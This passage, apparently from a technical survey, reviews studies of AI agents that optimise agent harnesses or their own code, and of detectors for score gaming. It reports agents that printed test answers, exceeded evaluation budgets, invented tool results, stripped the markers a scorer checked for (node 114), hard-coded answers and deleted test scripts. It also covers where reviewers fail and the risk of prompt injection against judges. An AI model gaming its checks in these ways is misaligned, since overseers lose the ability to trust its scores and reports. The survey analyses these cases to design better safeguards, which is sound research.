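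The main experiments allowed eight evaluations, each on a full training or validation set. It makes sense to limit evaluations because they account for most of the cost. Running the target agent once on all 89 command-line tasks cost about $180, while the optimiser's own work cost about $3 for the whole search. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) proposes to save money by concentrating evaluations on tasks near the limit of what the current harness can do.

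To test whether written rules would be enough, Ursekar and colleagues gave Claude Code similar limits without enforcing them. It printed test questions along with their answers. It also went over its budget, counting nine training evaluations against a limit of eight and arguing that one of them could count as shared. A language model acting as judge flagged ten violations, but six were messages about this same overrun. The judge was also told to look for hard-coded answers and flagged none. This was a single run, but it is a good reason to block access to test data instead of asking an agent not to look.

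VeRO's optimiser can still search the web, where copies of public benchmarks may include the answers, and nothing checks whether an edit has put memorised answers into the program.

### Where the edits helped

The target agents used GPT-4.1 mini, and every optimiser in this table used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Task | Start | Claude Code alone | GEPA | VeRO's own agent |
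|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, general questions | 7% | 13% | 21% | 26% |
| Online-shop customer service | 38% | 43% | 38% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 61% | 65% | 66% | 73% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 60% | 58% | 58% | 64% |
| Competition mathematics | 87% | 88% | 86% | 86% |
| Average | 50% | 53% | 54% | 61% |

The gains are mostly in the first three tasks, which require tools. A harness can give a model a better search tool, but it can do less to fix weak scientific reasoning. Allowing up to 32 evaluations made no real difference to the science and mathematics scores.

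Ursekar and colleagues conclude that VeRO is necessary for real gains, but their evidence is weak. Giving Claude Code the VeRO tools raised its average by only 2 points, and the rest of the lead comes from using a different coding agent.

The GAIA score is also too high. That task had no separate test set, so the winning version was chosen and scored on the same 87 questions. When Ursekar and colleagues reran the winners with the same settings, the average score was 19.5%. This looks like the winner's curse that affected GEPA and OpenEvolve.

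After the first round, more than half of the rounds included prompt edits, and the edits became less varied. Other kinds of edits still seem to have mattered, since VeRO's agent averaged 54% when it could change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, 7 points below the unrestricted version. GEPA did about as well under the same restriction.

Newer models search more widely. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in August under stricter conditions, where the optimiser saw only an overall validation score and a separate server held the test tasks. On questions about documents, Claude Opus 5 tried changes to all eight tracked parts of the harness, including retry rules and answer extraction. It raised accuracy from 34% to about 76%, which was 63% of the possible improvement. On all four tasks, optimisers that tried more kinds of change gained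 more, though they also made more changes overall. In most runs, the test score was still below the best validation score.

### Gains that did not carry over

Runs of the same optimiser can give very different results. In one VeRO configuration, the three customer-service agents averaged 51%, but the best reached 72%.

Without further edits, that best version also raised GPT-4.1's score from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 59% to 81%. A GAIA version transferred less reliably, gaining 8 points with the small model Qwen3-4B but losing 6 with Gemini Flash.

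An edit that improves an agent on one task can also make it worse on another. In a separate study, the optimiser gave a simple question-answering agent a tool that verified answers in several steps. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on GAIA but fell by 17.8 on SimpleQA, where the extra steps interfered with simple lookups. The fall on SimpleQA amounts to only eight answers, because the study used just 45 questions, but accuracy also fell by 5.4 points on a third set, which had 890 questions.

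On the command-line tasks, reducing errors was an imperfect proxy for passing more tasks, much as making legal moves is for playing well. The original agent passed 27 of the 89 tasks and crashed or timed out on 41. One optimised version cut those errors to 27 but still passed only 27 tasks, solving six new ones and failing six that the original had passed. It had fixed a bug that caused 11 of the crashes, but only one of those 11 tasks then passed. The best version passed 33 tasks without fixing that bug. All three optimised versions were scored on the tasks used to develop them, and each came from one run, so differences of a few tasks mean little.

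### Can a coding agent replace the search algorithm?

AutoHarness uses a fixed procedure to decide which version to edit next, as do GEPA and POLCA. VeRO leaves that decision to the coding agent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, tested how far this can go with ReASearch, a system in which one agent decides what to test, when to return to an older version and when to stop. They compared it with specialised methods on 14 tasks, some of which concern prompts or training scripts. These are five of the results, from runs with the same limit on evaluations:

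| Task | Best specialised method | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for command-line tasks | 42.2% (GEPA) | 53.3% |
| Prompt for competition mathematics | 50.7% (GEPA) | 52.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 12.5% (AdaEvolve) | 50.0% |
| Balancing load across processors | 0.198 (AdaEvolve) | 0.231 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4,329 (ShinkaEvolve) | 4,237 |

The puzzle result depends heavily on the model. ReASearch reached 50.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 11.7% with GPT-5, against 5.0% for AdaEvolve. The mathematics scores are too close to separate the methods on a test of only 30 problems.

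The improvement on command-line tasks came mostly from one instruction, which told the model to find and read the test scripts before starting. This may be sensible engineering, since the scripts specify what the finished work must do. But if the same scripts grade the task, the score partly measures how well the model follows the marking scheme. The best prompt from one run also scored 71.2% on the validation tasks, compared with an average of 53.3% on the test tasks. The original prompt had scored about 35% on both sets, so the test tasks were not simply harder.

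Li and colleagues argue that behaviours such as checking a promising result or abandoning a failed branch emerge from the agent's reasoning, but the code around the agent also contributes to them. When ReASearch optimises training scripts, this code refreshes the prompt every turn with the best result, the last 20 experiments and the agent's notes, and issues a warning when several evaluations pass without progress.

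Ordinary Claude Code had the same model and equivalent instructions but no such reminders. On five tasks that involved improving the training of other models, it tied with ReASearch on one and did worse on four. In image classification, it reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for ReASearch. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the reminders. On this evidence, a coding agent can take over most search decisions, provided that other code keeps showing it the history.

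Explicit search may still be useful. *HarnessFlow* (November 2026) has a coding agent write the edits while a tree search chooses which harness to work on. With 15 edits per benchmark, it averaged 69.5% on six benchmarks, 4 points more than Meta-Harness, which leaves that choice to the coding agent.

### Editing the harness or trying the task again

All these methods use a lot of computing on evaluations, and a simpler way to use it is to attempt each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness editing with making five attempts at each task. On 89 command-line tasks, a single attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time, averaged over three models. When the model made five attempts and picked the one it judged best, it succeeded 72.3% of the time. Five rounds of harness editing gave 67.4%,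 slightly worse than no editing.

Repeated attempts reached 82.0% when the tasks' own tests were used to identify a correct attempt. The edited harness reached 69.7% with a single attempt and 79.0% when one success in five attempts was enough. It also gave limited benefit on tasks it had not been developed on.

The comparison is slightly unfair to harness editing, because making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task, while a good harness needs writing only once. But that saving matters only if the harness is better, and here it barely was. Wang and colleagues found a more promising use in long games with unfamiliar rules, where rewriting the harness for each game beat repeated attempts that learned from earlier ones, by 80% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on a second set. These games give detailed feedback throughout, so a failed attempt reveals much more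 about what to change than a single pass-or-fail result would.

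## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the markers its scorer relied on

With VeRO, one coding agent edits another agent's harness. A coding agent can also edit its own harness, but then each edit also changes the optimiser, so one bad edit can spoil all the later ones. The strictest protection is to require a proof that each edit will help, as in the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The Darwin Gödel Machine, a working system from 2025, relies on benchmark scores instead. One version of it got a perfect score by removing the markers its scorer checked for.

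### Acceptance by proof

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works through possible rewrites of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. Its measure of success, the utility u, is usually the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

u(switch now) > u(keep the current program).

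The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the current program would find if it kept searching. Suppose switching to rewrite A now would earn 110 in total, while keeping the current program would lead to rewrite B and earn 120. The inequality is then false for A, so a consistent logic cannot prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal.

The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and the possible environments. Some proofs could be short. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some good rewrites, and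 it misses many more because its time and memory are limited.

Hardly any useful edit to an agent built on a language model can be proved useful in practice. For example, whether a new search tool helps a coding agent depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool's description, in software projects that nobody can list in advance. Axioms could state the code and the weights exactly, but nobody knows how to derive from them that the agent will fix more bugs.

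Requiring a proof would not prevent reward hacking either. It would rule out edits that only looked good by luck, but it would not fix a badly chosen reward. If the cleaning robot from the first section were a Gödel machine, it might prove that the dust-tipping program raises its utility, and then adopt that program.

### One generation

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The first agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The language models stayed fixed, but the agent could change its own prompts, tools and workflow. It could not change the outer program, which stored the archive, chose the parents and ran the tests.

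Each run had 80 iterations, and each iteration produced one new agent in five steps.

1. The outer program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, its log from a failed task, the patch it wrote, and the results of the benchmark's private tests. It then proposes one general improvement, phrased as a request to a software engineer.
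3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the proposal on its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and then 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two goes on to 200 tasks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

In step 1, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

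w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once it has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen.

The acceptance rule in step 5 does not depend on the score, so a working agent that scores below its parent still enters the archive and may become a parent itself. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, and AgentOptimizer's roll-back would have discarded both.

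### What the benchmark gains show

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the whole of Polyglot, the same agent scored 30.7% and the first agent 14.2%, so part of the gain on the 50 tasks was luck or overfitting. The useful edits included letting the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

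Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Three Polyglot runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there is fairly stable. The table gives only one figure for each alternative, with no measure of variation. On SWE-bench, the full system's run also cost more, at about $22,000 over about two weeks, compared with about $10,000 each for the runs with a fixed editor or no archive. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, and a search that produces more working agents has more to test.

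The agent developed on SWE-bench transferred well to other models and to another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent using the same model. With o3-mini, it solved 33% and the first agent solved 23%. On Polyglot, it scored 28.9%, almost as much as the agent developed on that benchmark.

The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. It ran on o3-mini during development, and with two Claude models it beat the first agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. On SWE-bench it scored 24.5%, against the first agent's 20%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take all these results as evidence of general improvement, but many of the Polyglot edits may have corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

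### Selection or diagnosis?

The five steps suggest that the agent improves by learning from its failures. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this using the public logs. The outer program usually picks the failed task at random, so if the diagnosis guides the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks. Of 145 edits, 12 (8.3%) fixed the failure that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The success rate on the parents' other failed tasks was 11.6%.

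The test was reasonably sensitive, with an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points. But it can't detect an edit that helps with all failures equally, and o1 was told to propose general improvements. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of a whole file, which is useful whichever failure prompted it.

Most edits in the SWE-bench run did about as much harm as good. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a simulation of the run where some edits helped and others hurt, but the average effect was zero, the best agent typically reached 51%, close to the real 50%. Selection from an archive is therefore enough to explain the rise in score, though the simulation doesn't rule out a contribution from the diagnoses.

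Self-editing did help in one respect, producing a working agent in 49% of the SWE-bench attempts, compared with 33% when the first agent made all the edits. The gap widened during the runs, to 55% against 23% in the second half. However, he found no sign that higher-scoring agents wrote edits that raised the score more.

If random variation and selection are enough to raise a score from 20% to 50%, they are also enough to find an edit that disables a check. Reward hacking can therefore occur even if the model that writes the edit does not intend it.

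### The invented tool calls

Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that when its prompt had become very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In their published example, it reported that six tests of a database feature had passed, although no test had run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, explains that the invented results became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated them as evidence that its changes worked.

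The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to see whether it could correct this habit. Every version attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, a version could earn one point if its log contained no invented tool use. If it earned that point, it could earn a second if Claude had used tools in every call. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. If each point was all or nothing, a score of 1.67 means the version earned both points on two tasks and one point on the third.

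The scorer detected made-up tool calls by searching the text Claude had written itself for special markers, which the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool really ran. Claude had presumably seen these markers around earlier tool calls and copied them when it made one up. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it.

The version numbered node 96 made real progress. The edits leading up to it first improved the records of tool use, so the agent's code could recognise an invented call. Several attempted remedies followed, such as deleting a claimed tool call from Claude's text if no tool had run. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result.

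Deleting invented calls may not stop Claude from inventing them. It also removes the text that the scorer searches for, so the score may not show whether Claude invents them less often. Deletion still helps, because the agent no longer mistakes an invented test result for a real one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count node 96 as a legitimate partial solution.

Node 114 reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits. Its code had originally logged the name, input and result of each tool call as three entries, each with a marker. The second edit replaced these with a single entry in a new format without markers, and reformatted the entry for Claude's reply to the result in the same way. Claude then had no markers to copy, so the scorer found none in its text, whether or not it was still inventing calls. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the underlying problem remained. A loop that returned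 its highest-scoring agent would have chosen node 114 over node 96.

The edit looks like harmless tidying. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a structured format, and the log still records every real tool call. The edit clearly broke an instruction, but the code doesn't show whether Claude meant to defeat the check or just preferred the new format, and the effect on selection is the same either way.

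This was possible because the score treated missing evidence as success. A safer check would require positive evidence, for example that the number of markers in the log matches the number of tools that ran.

Three tasks were also too few. The researchers reasoned that an agent that invents calls on one task will probably do so on others. But if a version invented calls on 30% of tasks, independently, it would still get through three tasks without inventing any 34% of the time, and the search had 150 chances to find a version that got lucky. Even with an accurate scorer, a difference between 1.67 and 2.0 would therefore be weak evidence of improvement.

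### What each safeguard caught

The instruction to leave the markers alone failed, as the written limits did when Claude Code exceeded its evaluation budget in the VeRO experiment.

Hiding the checking functions seems to have reduced such hacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that they were more frequent when the agent could see the functions, although they give no rates. But node 114 appeared while the functions were hidden. Its edit didn't require knowing the scorer's code, because the markers were in the agent's own code and the instruction not to change them had drawn attention to them.

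The agents ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with time limits and restricted network access, which kept them from damaging the host computer. The sandbox did not prevent what node 114 did, because node 114 changed only files it was allowed to change. A better boundary would have kept the logging out of the agent's reach, as the Cleanup follow-up did with its frozen validator. The sandbox itself could record which commands ran, and the scorer could compare that record with the agent's claims.

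Experiments by He with a small model, Qwen3-4B, suggest that such a boundary also prevents accidental damage. The model revised its own instructions for answering reasoning questions. When it could rewrite the line that set the length and format of its answers, its revisions of sound instructions lowered accuracy by 19 points on average. In a second study, the surrounding program supplied that line, and the average loss was at most 1 point. The two studies differed in other ways, so the protected line may not account for the whole difference.

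Because the archive records every change, the researchers could trace node 114's score to a particular edit. Sakana AI says this traceable lineage helped them catch the hack quickly. But someone still has to decide which edits to inspect, and a hack that raised a benchmark score from 41% to 43% would be much easier to miss than one that produced a perfect score after two edits.

Human inspection identified the edit as a hack. In the main experiments, o1 read the benchmark's private tests while diagnosing failures and could have passed on the answers. The researchers also inspected the logs and edits from these experiments and found no sign of memorised tests. The coding agent saw only o1's proposal, and the SWE-bench agent's good results on Polyglot are further evidence against memorisation.

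This field has long relied on human readers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. People can read 150 edits, but longer searches will need automated review, which the next section covers.

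Node 114 shows that this kind of tampering can arise without anyone asking for it, whereas the model in Gallego's Cleanup experiment wrote its exploits on request. One documented case is weak evidence of how often tampering happens. Sakana AI writes that the markers disappeared in "some cases", but neither account gives a number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at following the instruction or at finding ways round the check.

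### How later systems choose parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that they will have high-scoring descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to this. The scores that earlier systems used had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the later success of an agent's descendants. Their own system pools the results of an agent and all its descendants,

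successes in the whole family / tests in the whole family,

and this measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

Suppose agent A solves 20 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 33 and 34. Agent B solves 27 of 60 and has no children. The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose B about seven times as often as A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose A more often, because A and its children together solve 48% of their tasks and B solves 45%. Like AutoHarness, it chooses by Thompson sampling. It found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less processor time, and its best one solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks.

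Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of their measure, how well each agent's family will eventually do, could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each edit uses the same amount of resources, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none. The actual system only estimates the measure from past tests, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will make the same decisions.

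Pooling could make a hack like node 114's more harmful, because the false successes would also count for the node's ancestors. The search would then make more edits to agents in that lineage.

Other successors change the selection in different ways. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare agents in pairs and ranks potential parents by their wins. It also describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combines several branches of the archive in one edit, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which adds a reviewer agent that evolves alongside the coding agent.

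In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) largely keep the original selection rule but let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes edits, which the original system kept fixed. In five runs on Polyglot, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. In two other domains, where the agents had to imitate human judgements, the researchers expected overfitting, so they chose parents by their scores on separate validation tasks and kept further tasks for the final test. In the main experiments, the agents could not edit parent selection or scoring.

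## Vesper, EvilGenie and SpecBench: detecting programs that game their score

Human readers spotted the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers, in a search of 150 iterations. In May 2026, NEC researchers described Vesper, a system for discovering algorithms. A typical run with review switched on produced up to 568 programs, and a language model, rather than people, read them. Two benchmarks, EvilGenie and SpecBench, help to show when this kind of review works and when hidden tests work better.

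### How one false score spreads

If a search chooses parents by score, a cheating program supplies the starting code for later edits, and its children inherit the trick. The dust-tipping robot from the first section scores 810, while an honest program can score at most 40. A child that steers better but still tips out its dust will also beat every honest program. An edit that removes the tipping will look much worse, because the score falls from 810 to at most 40.

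This could happen quickly under Vesper's settings. Like OpenEvolve, Vesper divides its programs among islands. It has five, each with up to five programs. For 70% of new programs, it picks a parent from the top fifth by score, which is one program on a full island. A cheat with the top score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of new programs on its island. After every 50 programs, Vesper copies the best tenth of each island (presumably at least one program) to the neighbouring islands, so the cheat could reach all five islands in two rounds.

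### Vesper's reviewer

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) added a review between scoring and selection. A coding agent edits and tests a program in its own working copy, and an evaluator scores the result. A separate agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags cannot become parents.

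The test task was OpenEvolve's circle-packing problem, in which the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs and nobody reviewed them, the highest recorded scores exceeded 10 billion. A little geometry shows that these scores are impossible. The circles do not overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1, which means πΣr² ≤ 1. For a given Σr², the sum of the radii is largest when all the radii are equal, so

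Σr ≤ √(26Σr²) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

A one-line check could reject scores above 3 without a language model, and Ishibashi and colleagues did discard such scores before reporting results from the unreviewed runs. The reviewer is more useful for catching false scores below 3, such as 2.7, which would still be higher than any legitimate program's score.

The table shows results with and without review. Counts are averages over two runs, and each best score is from the higher-scoring run. In some runs, the agents could also search a database of earlier trials.

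| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs reviewed | Flagged | Best score with review | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 338 | 26 (7.8%) | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 568 | 92 (16.6%) | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that review improved the search with GPT-5.2-Codex, and cite 29 flagged programs out of 352, a count that probably comes from one of the two runs. But review did not raise the best score in any row. The unreviewed searches found programs that were just as good without cheating, even though programs that cheated could be selected as parents.

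Review had little chance to help on this task. GPT-5.2-Codex matched AlphaEvolve's result after about 4 million of its 40 million tokens, perhaps before a cheat had time to spread. After that, it had hardly any room to improve. A harder problem, where legitimate progress continues throughout the run, would be a better test.

Review also used part of the token budget, adding roughly 14,000 to 31,000 tokens per program, judging by the difference between the runs with and without it. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the number of programs by about a quarter. The reviewer was the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which averaged $1.05 per million tokens, so each review cost about 3 cents at most. Vesper reviewed every program that passed evaluation. Reviewing only those with scores high enough to enter the population would save most of the tokens used for review.

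### What the reviewer may have missed

The paper gives no error rates for the reviewer, so we don't know how many cheats it missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. Even a good reviewer will probably miss a cheat in a long search. If it had an independent 95% chance of catching each of 26 cheats, its chance of catching them all would be only 26% (0.95²⁶). Programs derived from a missed cheat are also reviewed, but they probably contain the same code that the reviewer missed before.

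The smaller model reviewed its own programs, so its count of zero could partly reflect cheating that it failed to recognise. But its unreviewed runs recorded no impossible scores either, which suggests that it did cheat less. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more, but two models on one task are weak evidence for a general trend, and the other studies in this section mostly suggest the opposite.

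Preventing these cheats might have been better than detecting them. Vesper's starting branch contains both the program and its evaluation code, and the agents have unrestricted access to the files in their working copies. If the official score came from those files, a scorer outside the agents' reach, like the frozen one in the Cleanup follow-up, would have ruled out some of these cheats, but not programs that exploit a flaw in the scorer through their ordinary output.

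### Rejected cheats can still spread

Agents can still read a cheat that has been barred from becoming a parent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in a shared record, where it was almost always labelled "rejected".

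The setting creates an unusually strong incentive to cheat, because no honest program can pass the faulty test. But it still offers a lesson for systems that show an optimiser its past failures, as AgentOptimizer does with rejected functions. A list of failed edits can save time if the edits were honest, but any cheats in it may teach the optimiser how to cheat. It is safer to keep the code of rejected cheats where only people and the reviewer can read it.

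Vesper's reviewer flagged programs about twice as often when the agents that wrote them could read the database. Ishibashi and colleagues report that only programs that passed review entered the database, so the agents should not have found flagged cheats there, though they could have copied cheats that the reviewer had missed. With only two runs per condition, the difference may also come from one successful trick that happened to spread early.

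Warnings worked better than rejection labels in Vaid's experiments. With one cheating teammate and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after a second warning, 2 did. However, somebody has to notice the fault before they can warn others about it.

### EvilGenie: three detectors and a human check

Vesper's results do not show how reliable a language model is as a reviewer. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured this by comparing several detectors with human judgement. The benchmark was released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026.

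It consists of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. The agent gets a problem statement, a blank solution file, a set of tests and the script that runs them. It has 10 minutes and can edit every file, so it can cheat by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. The researchers then apply three detectors:

- **Held-out tests.** They keep back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of 10, without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspect.
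- **A language-model judge.** It reads the problem and the final program, and classifies the program as legitimate, as reward hacking or as a *heuristic* solution. A heuristic solution has some real method but doesn't solve the whole problem, for example because it always gives the same answer for large inputs.
- **Detection of edited test files.** Any change to the tests or the test script, including deletion, raises a flag.

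A person reviewed the 27 flagged cases. The researchers only spot-checked the rest, so a cheat that got past every detector would probably not appear in their figures.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected some correct answers. Cheating was far more common on these, as the table shows.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
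|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These are older models, so the rates matter less now than the comparison of detectors. The contrast between clear and ambiguous problems is the most useful part of the table for anyone designing a score. Some of the ambiguous problems were almost impossible to pass honestly, so repairing bad tests would have removed much of the cheating.

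### How well the judge did

On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known cheat but wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, and the much older GPT-3.5 missed four cheats. On the ambiguous problems, a reasonable person could have sided with the judge in most of the disagreements.

This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Gabor and colleagues compared the judges on 308 programs written by Codex and Claude. They count 12 cheats among these, although their other figures add up to 11, and only four were on clear problems. A judge that catches 47% of cheats would have a 5% chance of catching all four, so the result doesn't establish a high detection rate.

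Gabor and colleagues note that another study found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench's real software projects than on contest problems. They expect detection to be harder when there is more code and the goal is more complicated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when they are used, without relying on a judge or a person. This method can measure cheating exactly, but only for the planted exploits.

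The held-out tests added little to the judge's findings. They raised 14 flags across the three agents: seven for cheats, three for heuristic solutions, and four for honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions by Claude passed every hidden test because the tests covered the problem badly. The file check caught only Gemini, which deleted the test script five times and modified it once. Its program was correct in all six cases.

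Hidden tests would do somewhat better in a search than these figures suggest. They missed some hard-coded programs because those programs had failed the visible tests. In a search, such programs would have low scores and rarely become parents. On the clear problems, two hard-coded programs passed all the visible tests, and the hidden tests flagged both.

Unlike hidden tests, a judge reads text written by the agent it is checking, and comments in that text can influence its verdict. Gabor and colleagues mention this danger, called *prompt injection*, but do not test it. In a long search, it can arise without any agent intending it, because any wording that happens to help a false program pass the judge will survive and spread.

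### SpecBench: hidden tests for large programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on much larger jobs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each comes with a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

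The measure of gaming is the gap

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests passed. A reference program passes both sets of tests for every task, so a gap of zero is always possible.

Coding agents worked on each task under one of three search strategies. The first revised a single program repeatedly, the second did the same but kept the best version, and the third, AIDE, branched out from the most promising version. Nearly all combinations of agent and strategy passed almost every visible test, but they did much worse on the hidden tests, especially on larger tasks. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

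No search strategy was reliably safer than the others. With Codex, branching gave the best hidden scores and keeping the best version gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, branching gave the largest gap. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Searching for longer didn't close the gaps, and the worst cases often got worse as the search continued.

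In one AIDE run, Codex wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE, which selects by score, chose it over the real compiler.

### Does a gap mean gaming?

Deliberate cheats like this were rare. Most failures came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from joined tables.

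Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. This groups together what the first section calls exploitation and overfitting, along with unfinished programs. Suppose a program doesn't game its tests, and each of its features works 95% of the time, independently of the others. A test that combines five features will then succeed only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time, which gives a gap of 18 points.

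In SpecBench's own case study, a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, because the separate test suite used in its development contained only valid ones. Nobody had optimised the compiler for SpecBench, so a gap can appear without any optimisation for the benchmark's visible tests.

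When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler widened by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could write the right program but had no evidence that it needed to. When the job is too hard, the agent may find more ways to satisfy the tests separately.

### Why the two benchmarks reach different conclusions

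The findings of EvilGenie and SpecBench are compatible because they use different kinds of hidden tests. EvilGenie draws its hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones. These can expose memorised answers, but they omit any kind of input that the whole pool omits. SpecBench's hidden tests are deliberately harder and check whether the parts of a large program work together.

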